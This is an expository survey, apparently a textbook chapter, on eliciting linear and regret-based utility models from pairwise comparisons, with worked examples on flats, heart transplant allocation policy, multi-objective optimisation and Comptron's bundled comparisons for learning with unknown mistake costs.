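Recovering the weights from random pairs can be impossible even if every answer is correct. Suppose that in every pair the larger flat is also brighter, quieter and closer to work. A person choosing between the two always picks that flat, whatever her weights are. Someone who cares only about size and someone who cares only about quiet therefore give identical answers, although their weight vectors are √2 apart. Any estimate is at least √2/2, or about 0.71, away from one of these vectors.

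The analyst can correctly predict every answer in this market, and he loses no utility by choosing for her as long as new flats resemble the old ones. But if he has to choose between a large, noisy flat and a small, quiet one, he could pick a flat with utility 0 when the other has utility 1.

Knowing the shape of the noise helps here, as it did with unrelated options. Suppose the larger flat leads by 0.5 on size and 0.1 on quiet. Under a logistic link, someone who cares only about size picks it 62% of the time, and someone who cares only about quiet picks it 52% of the time. The choice frequencies then determine the weights, provided the pairs differ from one another in enough directions.

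### Designing the pairs

An analyst who can design the options doesn't have to wait for informative pairs. To find out whether the weight on quiet is above some number c, he can describe one flat that scores 1 − c for quiet and 0 for everything else, and another that scores 0 for quiet and c for everything else. If w is the weight on quiet, the utility gap is

w(1 − c) − (1 − w)c = w − c,

so she prefers the first flat exactly when w exceeds c. He can now bisect the weight, just as he bisected the probability in a standard gamble.

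The algorithm of Ge and colleagues is a version of this. With m features, the possible weight vectors form a shape with m − 1 dimensions, such as a triangle for three features or a tetrahedron for four. The algorithm cuts this shape down as follows.

1. Choose m − 1 perpendicular axes inside the shape.
2. Find the shape's two extremes along the first axis, and place a cut halfway between them.
3. Construct two options whose feature differences are perpendicular to the hyperplane that contains both the cut and the origin. Her answer shows on which side of the cut the true weights lie.
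4. Keep that side and repeat until the remaining length is at most 2ε/√(m − 1). Then move on to the next axis.
5. Return the centre of the box that is left.

Every point of the box is within half the diagonal of its centre, and half the diagonal is √(m − 1)/2 × 2ε/√(m − 1) = ε. The number of questions is of order m log(√m/ε). With four features and ε = 0.01, each side has to shrink from at most √2 to about 0.0115. This takes seven halvings per axis, so 21 questions are enough for all three axes. Ge and colleagues show that each answer can still remove at least two fifths of the remaining length if the analyst can construct the options he wants only approximately.

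The options also have to make sense to the person comparing them. A perfectly quiet flat with no light or space is hard to imagine, and Ge and colleagues leave open how to keep questions about such made-up options meaningful.

### Designed pairs with noisy answers

Because one wrong answer can make a bisection discard the wrong half, Ge and colleagues ask each question T times. They compute p₀ = σ(ε/√(m − 1)), the chance of a correct answer when the utility gap equals the error allowed along one axis. If the split of answers differs from even by more than T(p₀ − 1/2)/2, they trust the majority and discard half of the shape. Otherwise they conclude that the true weights are close to the cut, keep the cut as the estimate for that axis and go on to the next. This rule saves them from repeating a question endlessly when the respondent is nearly indifferent.

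Repeating each question greatly increases the number of answers needed. Under a logistic link, p₀ − 1/2 is about ε/(4√(m − 1)), and T grows with the inverse square of p₀ − 1/2. With four features, ε = 0.01 and a 5% risk of failure, the constants in their proof give about 11.6 million repetitions per question, or roughly 240 million answers instead of 21.

Part of the reason is that the standard logistic link makes a person's choices very erratic when utilities lie between 0 and 1. She would choose a flat with perfect scores over one with no merits only 73% of the time. If her choices are ten times as sensitive to utility, the total falls by a factor of a hundred, to 2.4 million questions, which is still more than anyone will answer.

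Ge and colleagues state a much smaller count for Bradley-Terry noise, one that barely grows as ε shrinks, and conclude that designed pairs need far fewer answers than random ones. That count doesn't follow from their theorem, because the inverse square of p₀ − 1/2 grows like 16(m − 1)/ε². Random pairs that vary enough in every direction need a number of answers of order (m + ln(1/δ))/ε², which is no worse. Under noise, their bounds establish that the method using designed pairs works whatever pairs the market supplies, but not that it is faster than using random pairs.

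### From weight error to decision loss

Suppose the analyst has weights ŵ within a Euclidean distance ε of the true ones. His estimate of the utility of x is off by (ŵ − w)·φ(x). By the Cauchy-Schwarz inequality, this is at most the length of ŵ − w times the length of φ(x). Since m numbers between 0 and 1 form a vector of length at most √m,

|ŵ·φ(x) − u(x)| ≤ √m × ε.

Adding √m × ε to the estimate therefore gives a valid upper estimate, and subtracting it gives a valid lower one. If he picks the option with the highest estimated utility, the decision loss is at most 2√m × ε, by the 2ε rule for best guesses. With m = 4 and ε = 0.01, the margin is 0.02 and the loss is at most 0.04.

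The margin can be halved to 0.01 and the largest loss to 0.02. The true and learned weights each sum to 1, so the errors in the learned weights sum to 0, and subtracting 1/2 from every feature leaves (ŵ − w)·φ(x) unchanged. The shifted features lie between −1/2 and 1/2, so they form a vector of length at most √m/2.

No smaller bound holds in general. Suppose the learned weights are all 0.25 and the true weights are 0.255, 0.255, 0.245 and 0.245, a distance of 0.01. A flat that is perfect on the first two features and one that is perfect on the last two both have an estimated utility of 0.5. Their true utilities are 0.51 and 0.49, so choosing the second flat loses 0.02.

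With error-free answers, more precision is cheap. Three more questions, one per axis, halve the bound on the loss again.

All of this assumes that her utility is a weighted sum. If it differs from one by up to ζ at any option, her answers may contradict the best weights whenever the gap between two options is below 2ζ, even if she never makes a mistake. The analyst then has to treat her as an oracle with a tolerance and add ζ to the margin.

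### Heart transplants: the method

*Preference Elicitation for Policy Optimization and Application to Aligning Heart Transplantation* (Zilberstein, Anagnostides and colleagues, 2026) applies such a model to what a system for allocating donor hearts should achieve, a question on which people disagree. The rules for heart transplants in the United States are under review. Earlier surveys often asked which patient should come first. Zilberstein and colleagues instead asked people to compare the results of whole allocation systems, then used an optimisation program to find rules that produce good results.

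Each result has six features: the life years gained per donor heart, the one-year survival of waiting patients who receive no transplant, the share of patients who receive a transplant within a year, the transplant rates of two disadvantaged groups, and the distance the hearts travel, with shorter distances counted as better. The disadvantaged groups are patients who live in deprived communities and patients who are hard to match for biological reasons.

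Assuming a linear model is partly a necessity. If we know only that more of a good thing is never worse, the number of comparisons needed to find the result that maximises the total utility of just two people can grow exponentially with the number of features. For linear utilities with m features, Zilberstein and colleagues prove a lower bound of order m log(1/ε). This is because the number of weight vectors the analyst has to tell apart grows like (1/ε)^(m − 1), and Q questions with three possible answers (A, B or "too close to call") can distinguish at most 3^Q. For six features and ε = 0.05, this gives about 14 questions, leaving out a constant.

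Their algorithm has two phases. In the first, it keeps the set of weights compatible with the answers so far and computes a central point of that set. It then asks for a comparison between two results that are equally good at the central weights but differ in the direction in which the weights are most uncertain. Either answer cuts the set through the middle. When the set is small enough, its diameter bounds the error in the weights. This guarantee is only ex post, since nobody can tell beforehand how many questions the algorithm will need.

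The second phase provides an ex ante bound, a limit on the expected number of questions that is known before any are asked. It adapts a method from *Combinatorial Optimization using Comparison Oracles* (Cohen-Addad and colleagues, 2025). The algorithm starts from a fine grid of imaginary results, each scaled to length 1. The best of all results of length 1 has features proportional to the weights, so finding it gives the weights, which are also scaled to length 1. The respondent sorts a random sample from the grid by pairwise comparisons. If she ranks A above B and B above C, the differences A − B and B − C both have non-negative utility. Any result D for which A − D is a sum of positive multiples of these differences can't be better than A, so the algorithm removes it without asking about it. Each round removes at least half of the grid on average.

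The expected number of questions is of order m² log²(1/ε) log(m log(1/ε)), plus the questions asked in the first phase. With six features and ε = 0.05, the formula gives about 930, ignoring the constant factor, which is far more than the algorithm needed in practice.

### How it coped with errors

In simulations with six features and 20 random sets of true weights, the two phases together needed fewer questions to reach the target than either phase alone, and about as many as the bisection method of Ge and colleagues. Random questioning didn't reach the target within 250 questions. When the simulated respondents made errors on options they were nearly indifferent between, the performance of bisection worsened most, and the two-phase algorithm's weight error was 30% lower than bisection's.

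The two-phase algorithm handles errors better because it can allow a tolerance τ. If she prefers A to B, it requires only that A's utility be at least B's minus τ, so one mistaken answer near indifference doesn't exclude the true weights. The tolerance doesn't protect against a careless answer to an easy question. *Coordinate-wise Polyhedral Method for Eliciting Multivariate Linear Utility and Univariate Nonlinear Utility* (2026) assumes error-free answers, but it describes a remedy by Bertsimas and O'Hair that allows a limited number of past answers to be wrong, wherever they occur.

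The tolerance also weakens the guarantee, and the promised 0.05 holds only for respondents who make no errors. When the second phase infers that D is worse than A by adding up several comparisons, it adds up their errors too. Zilberstein and colleagues limit the total multiplier to B, so a removed result can be better than the current leader by little more than Bτ. They used B = 4 and a tolerance τ of 0.01, which gives 0.04. For vectors of length 1, a utility shortfall of q corresponds to a weight error of √(2q), so 0.04 allows a weight error of about 0.28.

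If the weights are scaled to length 1, an error of 0.05 in the weight vector changes the utility of a hypothetical result of length 1 by at most 0.05. The guarantee is weaker for real results, because six scores between 0 and 1 can form a vector of length √6, which raises the bound on the utility error to about 0.12.

### What the participants wanted

Twenty-six people recruited through academic communities completed the survey, and 14 of them had doctorates. Another 22 dropped out after an average of about eight questions, and the analysis excludes them. The 26 who finished answered between 17 and 74 questions, with a mean of 39.8.

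Each then compared ten more random pairs. The learned weights predicted 75.8% of these answers, or 80.0% excluding the "too close to call" responses. If we count wrong predictions as correct when the estimated utility gap was at most 0.1, the first figure rises to 91.2%. So most of the wrong predictions concerned pairs that looked nearly equal, as the argument about mistakes that lose little utility would suggest. But the gaps come from the learned weights, which are themselves in question, and 0.1 is not small on this scale, since the study reports a total improvement over current policy of only 0.133.

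Zilberstein and colleagues also tested whether language models could predict the answers better than the linear model by using explanations that 13 participants had written. The best language model predicted 79.2% of the answers correctly and the linear model 82.3%, a difference of four answers out of 130. This is weak evidence that the linear model is better, but it gives no sign that the explanations contained something the weights had missed.

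On average, participants put a weight of 0.37 on life years gained, 0.28 on survival while waiting, 0.12 on the overall transplant rate, 0.10 and 0.09 on the rates of the biologically and socially disadvantaged groups, and 0.04 on distance. They disagreed considerably, with a standard deviation of 0.20 for the weight on survival while waiting. Averaging the weights maximises the participants' total utility only if the normalisation makes their utilities comparable.

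Zilberstein and colleagues then trained an allocation policy to maximise average utility, using data from January to March 2019, and simulated it on the rest of that year. They compared it with current policy, with a "greedy" policy that gives each heart to the patient who would gain the most life years, and with the best allocation in hindsight.

| Policy | Life years gained per heart | Transplant rate, deprived communities | Miles per heart | Utility | Ratio to hindsight |
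|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Current | 4.53 | 58.8% | 610 | 0.308 | 0.66 |
| Greedy | 10.21 | 60.8% | 745 | 0.430 | 0.92 |
| Trained on elicited weights | 10.10 | 66.2% | 731 | 0.441 | 0.95 |
| Best in hindsight | 10.06 | 67.3% | 322 | 0.466 | 1.00 |

The ratios in the last column depend on the zero of the utility scale, which is a convention. Adding 0.2 to every utility would raise the ratio for current policy from 0.66 to 0.76. Ratios of differences don't depend on the zero. By that measure, the trained policy closes 84% of the gap between current policy and the best allocation in hindsight, and the greedy policy closes 77%.

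Most of the improvement therefore required no elicitation, since the greedy policy ignores the participants' weights. The trained policy is also better than current policy on every feature except distance, so it would have scored higher under many other sets of weights. The elicited weights matter mainly for choosing between the trained and greedy policies, where they favour giving up 0.11 life years per heart for higher transplant rates in both disadvantaged groups.

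## Asking only enough to make one good decision

The participants in the heart transplant study answered about 40 questions each because the researchers wanted weights that would stay useful as the available policies changed. Someone choosing one flat from a list can often stop much sooner, because she only needs to know that no other flat on the list could be much better than the one she takes, not what her weights are.

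Minimax regret elicitation aims to ask only enough questions to make one good decision. In 1951, the statistician Leonard Savage wrote about judging decisions by their worst-case regret. From the early 2000s, Craig Boutilier, a computer scientist at the University of Toronto, and his co-authors used this criterion to choose which questions to ask and when to stop. In their work, regret means the loss from a single decision, not a sum over rounds.

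### The worst case for each option

Let S be the compatible set, which contains every utility function that agrees with all the answers so far. Braziunas and Boutilier (2012), in *Minimax regret based elicitation of generalized additive utilities*, define the criterion in three steps:

- The pairwise maximum regret of x against y is the most that someone could lose by taking x instead of y: PMR(x, y) = max [u(y) − u(x)] over all u in S.
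- The maximum regret of x is its pairwise maximum regret against the worst rival: MR(x) = max PMR(x, y) over all available y.
- The minimax regret choice is the x with the smallest MR(x).

If the true utility function is in S, choosing x loses at most MR(x). This bound is never looser than one based on separate upper and lower estimates, because both terms in PMR come from the same utility function. For example, two flats that are identical except that one is quieter may have utility intervals that overlap almost completely, but choosing the quieter one over the other causes no regret under any function in S.

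When utility is a weighted sum of features, each PMR is the solution of a linear program:

maximise Σ wᵢ(φᵢ(y) − φᵢ(x))

subject to wᵢ ≥ 0, Σ wᵢ = 1, and Σ wᵢ(φᵢ(a) − φᵢ(b)) ≥ 0 for every answer "a over b".

For n options there are n(n − 1) such programs, or 34,410 for 186 flats. Braziunas and Boutilier avoid most of them by keeping a short list of rivals. They find the option that does best against the rivals on the list, find the rival that is worst for this option, add it to the list, and repeat until no rival makes the result worse. The procedure also works when there are too many options to list, but each step then requires a mixed-integer program, a linear program in which some variables must be whole numbers.

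### Two questions about three options

Suppose each option has two features, a and b, and its utility is w·a + (1 − w)·b. The options are A = (1, 0), B = (0, 1) and C = (0.6, 0.6), so A is worth w, B is worth 1 − w, and C is worth 0.6 whatever w is. The chooser's true w is 0.48, so C is best, but the analyst doesn't know w.

| Answers so far | Possible w | MR(A) | MR(B) | MR(C) | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
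| None | 0 to 1 | 1 | 1 | 0.4 | C |
| C over A | 0 to 0.6 | 1 | 0.2 | 0.4 | B |
| C over A, C over B | 0.4 to 0.6 | 0.2 | 0.2 | 0 | C |
| The same two, each with a tolerance of 0.05 | 0.35 to 0.65 | 0.3 | 0.3 | 0.05 | C |

In the simplest form of the current-solution strategy, the analyst asks for a comparison between the minimax regret choice and the rival that causes its maximum regret. At the start, the choice is C, and its worst rivals are A (if w = 1) and B (if w = 0). The analyst asks about A, and the answer "C over A" means that w ≤ 0.6.

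The recommendation now switches to B, even though the answer favoured C, because B could be better than C by as much as 0.4 (when w is 0) but worse by at most 0.2 (when w is 0.6). A cautious decision maker would still take C, whose lowest possible utility is 0.6, against 0.4 for B. The next question compares B with C, and the answer "C over B" gives 1 − w ≤ 0.6. Now w can still be anywhere from 0.4 to 0.6, but C has zero regret throughout that range.

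An analyst who bisected w instead would need four questions to prove that C is best, because after the first three, at 0.5, 0.25 and 0.375, w could still be below 0.4. *Regret-based Reward Elicitation for Markov Decision Processes* (2012) compares similar strategies on randomly generated sequential decision problems. Halving the largest remaining gap reduced regret more slowly than the current-solution strategy, but it doesn't require computing the minimax regret before every question. Minimax regret choices also had much lower true regret than cautious ones.

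The current-solution strategy is a heuristic. If the list is fixed and her answers contain no errors, it will finish by the time she has compared every pair, but there is no useful general bound on how much sooner it will stop.

### Cars and flats with dependent features

A weighted sum assumes that each feature contributes separately. This is often wrong. A large boot may matter more in a car that seats seven, for example. Generalised additive utilities allow for this by adding up utilities of small groups of attributes, where one attribute may belong to several groups:

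u(x) = u₁(attributes in group 1) + … + uₘ(attributes in group m).

Braziunas and Boutilier distinguish two kinds of question about such a utility. A local question concerns one group of attributes, with the attributes that interact with it fixed at reference levels. It may ask someone to compare two settings of the group, or to compare one setting with a lottery over the group's best and worst settings. An anchor question concerns complete options and shows how much one group matters relative to another. Local questions are easier to answer, since people struggle to compare options on more than five or six attributes at once.

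For lottery questions, the current-solution strategy scores only the parameters that affect the difference between the current choice and its worst rival. Each score is half the parameter's remaining range multiplied by its effect on that difference, and the next question is about the midpoint of the highest-scoring parameter's range.

Braziunas and Boutilier tested this on a car rental problem with 26 attributes, 61 billion possible cars and 378 utility parameters, and on a database of 186 flats with 156 parameters. In the car problem, every strategy except the one that used only local comparisons cut maximum regret from 0.30 to 0.05 in fewer than 40 questions. Comparisons were very effective for about the first ten questions, but lottery questions did better after that. Only the strategies that included anchor questions brought regret to zero. These results are averages over 20 simulated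 users who made no mistakes, so they show how much information the questions can provide but don't test whether people can answer them reliably.

### RIGA

*RIGA* (Benabbou, Leroy and Lust, 2023) applies the current-solution strategy to problems with several competing objectives, such as packing a knapsack or planning a tour.

1. Take a pool of compatible weight vectors, and use an ordinary solver to find the best or nearly best solution for each.
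2. Ask current-solution questions until one solution's maximum regret against the rest of the pool falls to a threshold.
3. Keep that solution and the ones most similar to it, mix and perturb their weight vectors to create new ones, and repeat.

The method also handles some utilities that aren't weighted sums of the objectives. A weighted sum never ranks the option (0.45, 0.45) above both A and B, because one of them is always worth at least 0.5. Someone who dislikes unbalanced results might prefer it, though. An ordered weighted average can represent this preference by sorting each option's scores and giving more weight to the worst one. The result is linear in the weights, so linear programs can still compute the regrets. The Choquet integral, which RIGA also supports, gives weights to combinations of objectives as well.

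The table gives average results over 50 runs for weighted sums of six objectives. The error is the gap to the best solution, as a percentage of its value.

| Method | Knapsack, 100 items: questions | Error | Tour of 50 cities: questions | Error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RIGA | 14.1 | 0.71% | 24.0 | 0.33% |
| NEMO (genetic algorithm, fixed number of questions) | 15 | 1.86% | 20 | 9.50% |
| IEEP (solves the problem at the corners of the compatible set) | 25.1 | 0.19% | 23.4 | 0.21% |
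| Two-phase (lists good solutions first, then asks) | 32.7 | 0.19% | 31.1 | 2.37% |
| Local search with questions | 52.7 | 0.09% | 34.1 | 1.69% |

RIGA's main advantage over IEEP on the tours is speed. RIGA took 12 seconds and IEEP took 173, but IEEP needed about as many questions and had a smaller error. With 300 cities and six objectives, RIGA still needed only about 24 questions, and its error was 1.12%.

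Accepting a slightly larger error can greatly reduce the number of questions. In knapsack problems with five objectives, raising the stopping threshold from 0 to 0.3 cut the average number of questions from 42.9 to 13.9, while the error rose from 0.09% to 0.21%.

Even a threshold of 0 doesn't guarantee the best solution, because RIGA computes regret only against the solutions in its pool. Benabbou and colleagues acknowledge that RIGA has no theoretical guarantee on the quality of its result. IEEP has one if the solver is exact, but it may need exponentially many questions. The simulated answers in these tests also contained no errors.

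### What one wrong answer can do

Suppose the person choosing between A, B and C may answer wrongly whenever the utility gap is below 0.05. "C over A" then implies only that 0.6 ≥ w − 0.05, so w ≤ 0.65, and "C over B" implies w ≥ 0.35. C is still the minimax regret choice, but its regret bound rises from 0 to 0.05, as the last row of the earlier table shows. The bound is exact, because someone with w = 0.65 could give these answers and lose 0.05 by taking C.

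Repeating the two questions wouldn't help, since she could make the same mistakes again, but questions about options that aren't on offer can help. If she prefers (0, 1) to (0.75, 0), then 1 − w ≥ 0.75w − 0.05, so w ≤ 0.6. If she also prefers (1, 0) to (0, 0.75), then w ≥ 0.4, and C has zero regret again. With w = 0.48, the utilities of the two options in each question differ by more than 0.05, so she will give these answers.

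These bounds hold only if the true utility is in the compatible set. For example, someone whose w is 0.9 values A at 0.9 and C at only 0.6, but she might carelessly answer "C over A". If she then correctly answers "C over B", the analyst concludes that w is between 0.4 and 0.6 and reports zero regret for C, but she loses 0.3 by taking it. A tolerance of 0.05 doesn't help much, because it raises the reported bound only to 0.05, while the loss is still 0.3.

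More questions about the three options won't expose the mistake. She will correctly prefer A to B, from which the analyst learns only that w ≥ 0.5. If he instead happens to ask her to compare (0.5, 0) with (0, 1), she will choose the first, which requires w ≥ 2/3. No w satisfies all her answers, so he learns that something is wrong, but not which answer to distrust.

When answers contradict each other, an updated version of NEMO removes the oldest ones until some utility function fits the rest. In this example, that would remove the careless answer, because it came first. In other cases the oldest answer may be correct, and the rule doesn't detect mistakes that cause no contradiction.

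The compatible set can also exclude the true utility when the answers are honest but the model is wrong, as when a person weights probabilities in the standard gamble. *Adaptive Preference Elicitation in Preference Robust CPT-Based Shortfall* (2026) gives such an example. *Eliciting Von Neumann-Morgenstern utility from discrete choices with response error* (2026) also considers a person whose utility depends on her circumstances, so she may answer the same question differently on different days without making a mistake.

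### Making the compatible set more forgiving

Campigotto, Battiti and Passerini (2015) objected in *Learning Modulo Theories for preference elicitation in hybrid domains* that the minimax regret methods of the time could not handle inaccurate or contradictory answers. Later methods partly address this objection, and they differ in which mistakes they can handle.

In *Robust Active Preference Elicitation*, Vayanos, Ye and colleagues (2020) wanted to help a Los Angeles agency choose a policy for allocating scarce housing to homeless people. They give the k-th answer a slack εₖ, so that "a over b" means u(a) − u(b) > −εₖ. The slacks can add up to at most a budget Γ. If Γ is 0.1, either of the two answers about A, B and C could use the whole budget, so w may be anywhere from 0.3 to 0.7, and C has a maximum regret of 0.1.

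To choose the budget, Vayanos and colleagues suppose that random shocks with standard deviation σ disturb the utilities. For K questions and a desired probability p of covering the errors, they suggest

Γ = 2σ√K × erf⁻¹(2p − 1),

where erf⁻¹ is the inverse of the error function, a standard function related to the normal distribution. With ten questions and p = 0.95, this gives about 7.4σ.

In the formula, positive and negative shocks cancel, although slacks can't be negative. For ten questions the budget is still ample, since the slack needed averages at most about 2.4σ. But the slack needed can grow in proportion to the number of questions, while the budget grows only with the square root of that number. With 100 questions whose utility gaps are all close to σ, the slack needed averages about 24σ and the budget is only 23σ, so the true utility would be excluded about half the time.

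Limiting how many answers can be wrong, rather than how wrong they can be, protects against careless mistakes. *Modified Polyhedral Method to Elicit Shape-Free Utility and Reduction of Conservatism* (2025) describes how to do this in an appendix, extending the Bertsimas and O'Hair remedy to nonlinear utilities. Each answer has a variable that is 1 if the answer is wrong and 0 otherwise. Setting it to 1 cancels the constraint from that answer, and another constraint caps the share of answers that may be wrong.

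If one of the two answers about A, B and C may be wrong, w could be anything from 0 to 1, and the regret of C returns to 0.4. If she answers each question twice, in the same way, and at most one of the four answers is wrong, then both answers to each question must be right. So w is between 0.4 and 0.6, and C has zero regret. Asking the two questions again protects against one mistake of any size, as long as she doesn't repeat it from memory. Vayanos and colleagues consider this approach too conservative because it allows for mistakes on easy questions, which their own model largely rules out, but someone worried about carelessness has reason to prefer an approach that allows for them.

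Bayesian methods start with a probability distribution over the weights, and each answer makes some weights more probable and others less, without excluding any utility function. Suppose all values of w are equally probable at first and each answer is correct with probability 0.9. After "C over A" and "C over B", there is a 69% chance that w is between 0.4 and 0.6, and the expected loss from taking C is about 0.06. If she answers both questions the same way again, and her errors are independent, the expected loss falls below 0.01. The loss could still be as high as 0.4, and the probabilities depend on the assumed starting distribution and error rate.

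*Preference Construction* (2025) uses a Bayesian model that does not rule out the true preferences when answers conflict, and picks questions by how much they should reduce uncertainty. *Bayesian Deck-of-cards-based Ordinal Regression with Sequential Preference Elicitation* (2026) simulates inconsistent answers. After one session, raising the inconsistency setting from 0% to 50% reduced an accuracy score from 0.150 to 0.139 for one new method, and from 0.131 to 0.112 for an existing one. This was a mild test, because a single session can't produce contradictions between sessions.

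Another way to reduce errors is to let people say they are undecided. In simulations with five features, *Internal Pluralism and the Limits of Pairwise Comparisons* (2026) finds that methods that use such answers reach a low worst-case regret much faster than methods that ignore them. It also warns against relying on averages, because one kind of respondent caused more regret on average while another caused more in the worst case.

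Some new work still makes no allowance for errors. *High-dimensional Regret Minimization* (2025) lets users say that none of the displayed attributes matters to them, but still assumes that their answers fit one fixed set of weights.

### A bound for one list may fail for the next

Suppose someone else rents flat C just after the analyst proves it is the best. The chooser must now decide between A and B, and her two answers leave w between 0.4 and 0.6. Either flat could be worse than the other by 0.2, so the minimax regret has risen from 0 to 0.2. Zilberstein and colleagues raise this as a general objection to minimax regret elicitation, since a regret bound for one set of options does not usually transfer to another.

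The answers themselves still apply to the new list, so the analyst can keep the compatible set, compute the regrets for the new options, and ask more questions if necessary. Here, one error-free comparison of A with B is enough. The objection is more serious when he can't go back to the respondent, or when the options change so often that he would have to keep asking.

The old answers also limit how much the analyst can lose on any new list. If he guesses that w is 0.5, he is off by at most 0.1. For options with scores between 0 and 1, that error changes the estimated utility gap between two options by at most 0.2, so choosing by the guess loses at most that much. Halving the range of w three more times would reduce the limit to 0.025.

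Minimax regret can provide such general protection if the analyst computes it over a rich enough set of imaginary options. Zilberstein and colleagues use all imaginary options of length 1, the kind their algorithm searches. Since a utility shortfall of q among these options corresponds to a weight error of √(2q), a maximum regret of ε²/2 guarantees a weight error of at most ε. For ε = 0.05, the regret has to fall to 0.00125, far lower than most single decisions require. In their simulations with six features, minimax regret elicitation adapted this way needed more questions than their two-phase algorithm.

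## Comparing bundles of decisions when mistakes differ in cost

Renting a flat is a single choice, but many choices follow a rule that has to be fixed in advance. A rule for when a car should brake will misjudge some objects, and misjudging a stop sign is worse than misjudging a postbox. *Agnostic Learning with Unknown Utilities* (Bhatia, Bartlett and colleagues, 2021) studies how to choose a rule from a limited class when no rule in the class is right everywhere and nobody can put a number on how bad each mistake is. "Agnostic" means that the learner doesn't assume the class contains a perfect rule.

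Suppose each situation x allows two decisions. Let g(x) be the utility of the preferred decision minus that of the other one, so g(x) is the cost of a mistake in x. The average cost of a rule f is

L(f) = the average over all situations of g(x) where f makes a mistake, and of 0 where it doesn't.

The excess risk of f, which is the decision loss per situation, is L(f) minus the average cost of f*, the best rule in the class. Utilities lie between 0 and 1 but can otherwise follow any pattern, so the cost of a mistake in one situation can't be inferred from its cost in another. This assumption is much weaker than assuming that utility is a weighted sum, as was done for flats and heart transplants.

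### Three clusters and one cut-off

Bhatia and colleagues illustrate the difficulty with situations that fall into three clusters, where every available rule gets at least one cluster wrong. A similar problem arises if a museum curator wants the climate control on when it is cold or hot and off when it is mild. Cold days make up 30% of the year, mild days 50% and hot days 20%. The controller accepts only one temperature cut-off, so it can run the system below the cut-off (wrong on hot days), above it (wrong on cold days), always (wrong on mild days) or never (wrong on cold and hot days).

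If an analyst asks the curator whether she wants the system on or off on a particular day, the curator will say "on" for cold and hot days and "off" for mild ones. She would give the same answers whether she mainly feared heat damage or mainly resented the electricity bill, so the analyst can't tell from them which mistake to accept, no matter how many days he asks about.

Whichever rule the analyst picks, its mistakes might cost 1 each while all other mistakes cost almost nothing. His safest pick is the rule that is wrong only on hot days, the rarest kind, and even that rule could have an excess risk of nearly 0.2. If some rule in the class were right everywhere, single comparisons would be enough, because he could look for the rule that matches all her answers and the costs would not matter.

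### Bundles as a measuring device

Bhatia and colleagues therefore let the learner ask about several situations at once. A k-comparison presents k situations and two lists of decisions for them, and the oracle reports which list has the higher total utility. It prefers the decisions y₁, …, yₖ to z₁, …, zₖ when

u(x₁, y₁) + … + u(xₖ, yₖ) ≥ u(x₁, z₁) + … + u(xₖ, zₖ).

With k = 1, this is the ordinary question about one situation. With larger k, the analyst can ask the curator whether she would rather have the system off on ten cold days or on three hot days, with the right setting on the remaining days. Her answer shows whether ten times the cost of a cold-day mistake is more or less than three times the cost of a hot-day mistake. The numbers of days weight the two costs, as probabilities do in a standard gamble.

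Their algorithm, Comptron, uses such questions to estimate the cost of a mistake in each of n sampled situations.

1. Ask for the preferred decision in each situation. This takes n questions.
2. Find the situation where a mistake costs most, by comparing two mistakes at a time and keeping the costlier one. This takes n − 1 questions. Call the largest cost u_max.
3. For every other situation x, set mistakes on k/2 copies of x against mistakes on j copies of the costliest situation. If the oracle would rather accept the mistakes on x, then (k/2) × g(x) ≤ j × u_max, so 2j × u_max/k is an upper estimate of g(x). If not, it is a lower estimate.
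4. Bisect on j, which runs from 0 to k/2, until the upper and lower estimates come from neighbouring values of j. Return the upper estimate.

The learner then picks the rule with the lowest estimated average cost on the sample.

The final bracket around each g(x) has width 2u_max/k. If k is a power of two, the bisection takes log₂k − 1 questions per situation, bringing the total to about n(log₂k + 1), or order n log k. Doubling k halves the width and adds only one question per situation, but it also doubles the size of the questions.

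The answers reveal only ratios to u_max, never u_max itself, but the choice of rule doesn't depend on the unit of cost.

### From the width to the excess risk

Write ĝ(x) for the upper estimate, L̂(f) for the average cost computed from these estimates, and f̂ for the rule with the lowest L̂. For now, let all averages be over the sample. Let s be the share of situations in which the best rule, f*, makes a mistake. Then

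L(f̂) ≤ L̂(f̂) ≤ L̂(f*) ≤ L(f*) + s × 2u_max/k.

The first step holds because no estimate is too low, and the second because f̂ has the lowest estimated cost. The third holds because each estimate is too high by at most 2u_max/k, and an overestimate raises the estimated cost of f* only where f* makes a mistake. The excess risk on the sample is therefore at most s × 2u_max/k.

This is the bound for a cautious choice, since an upper estimate of a rule's cost is a lower estimate of its utility. The factor s can make the bound much smaller than the width. For example, if the width is 0.5 and the best rule departs from the preferred decision in only 5% of situations, the excess risk is at most 0.025. If the best rule never departs from that decision, the excess risk is zero, however coarse the estimates are.

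Comptron returns upper estimates, although they are called lower estimates in an appendix to the paper. The difference matters because, with lower estimates, the same argument would give a bound that depends on the share of mistakes made by the learned rule rather than by the best rule. The advantage is that the learner can compute the learned rule's share.

The rule also has to work in situations outside the sample, where the learner knows nothing about the costs. Bhatia and colleagues call it surprising that estimates for the sampled situations are enough. They are enough because a rule's excess risk depends only on average costs, and for a simple class of rules, averages over a large sample are close to averages over all situations. With the museum's four rules and 1,000 randomly chosen days, Hoeffding's inequality puts all four sample averages within about 0.05 of the true ones with 95%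 probability, so sampling adds at most about 0.1 to the excess risk. Larger bundles don't reduce this amount, and the excess risk that comes from the width remains however many days are sampled.

### Bundles of four and twenty days

Suppose the loss from a mistake is 1 on a hot day, 0.45 on a cold day and 0.15 on a mild day, when it only wastes electricity. To keep sampling error out of the example, let the sample have the same shares of cold, mild and hot days as the year.

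| Rule | Wrong on | True average cost | Estimate, k = 4 | Estimate, k = 20 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| On below the cut-off | Hot days (20%) | 0.200 | 0.200 | 0.200 |
| On above the cut-off | Cold days (30%) | 0.135 | 0.150 | 0.150 |
| Always on | Mild days (50%) | 0.075 | 0.250 | 0.100 |

With k = 4, the analyst asks the curator to compare mistakes on two days of one kind with a mistake on one hot day. The curator would rather accept mistakes on two mild days (0.30 in total) or two cold days (0.90) than on one hot day. A mistake on a mild or cold day therefore has a cost between 0 and 0.5, and Comptron returns 0.5 for both. The analyst leaves the system off on cold days and loses 0.06 per day compared with the best rule, always keeping it on. The bound on this loss is 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.25.

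With k = 20, he compares ten days of one kind with up to ten hot days, so the width is 0.1. Ten mild days cost 1.5 in total, which is between the cost of one hot day and two, and ten cold days cost 4.5. The upper estimates are therefore 0.2 for a mild day and 0.5 for a cold day, and he picks the right rule. The bound is now 0.1 × 0.5 = 0.05. The second-best rule is 0.06 worse than the best, so the bound alone guarantees the right pick.

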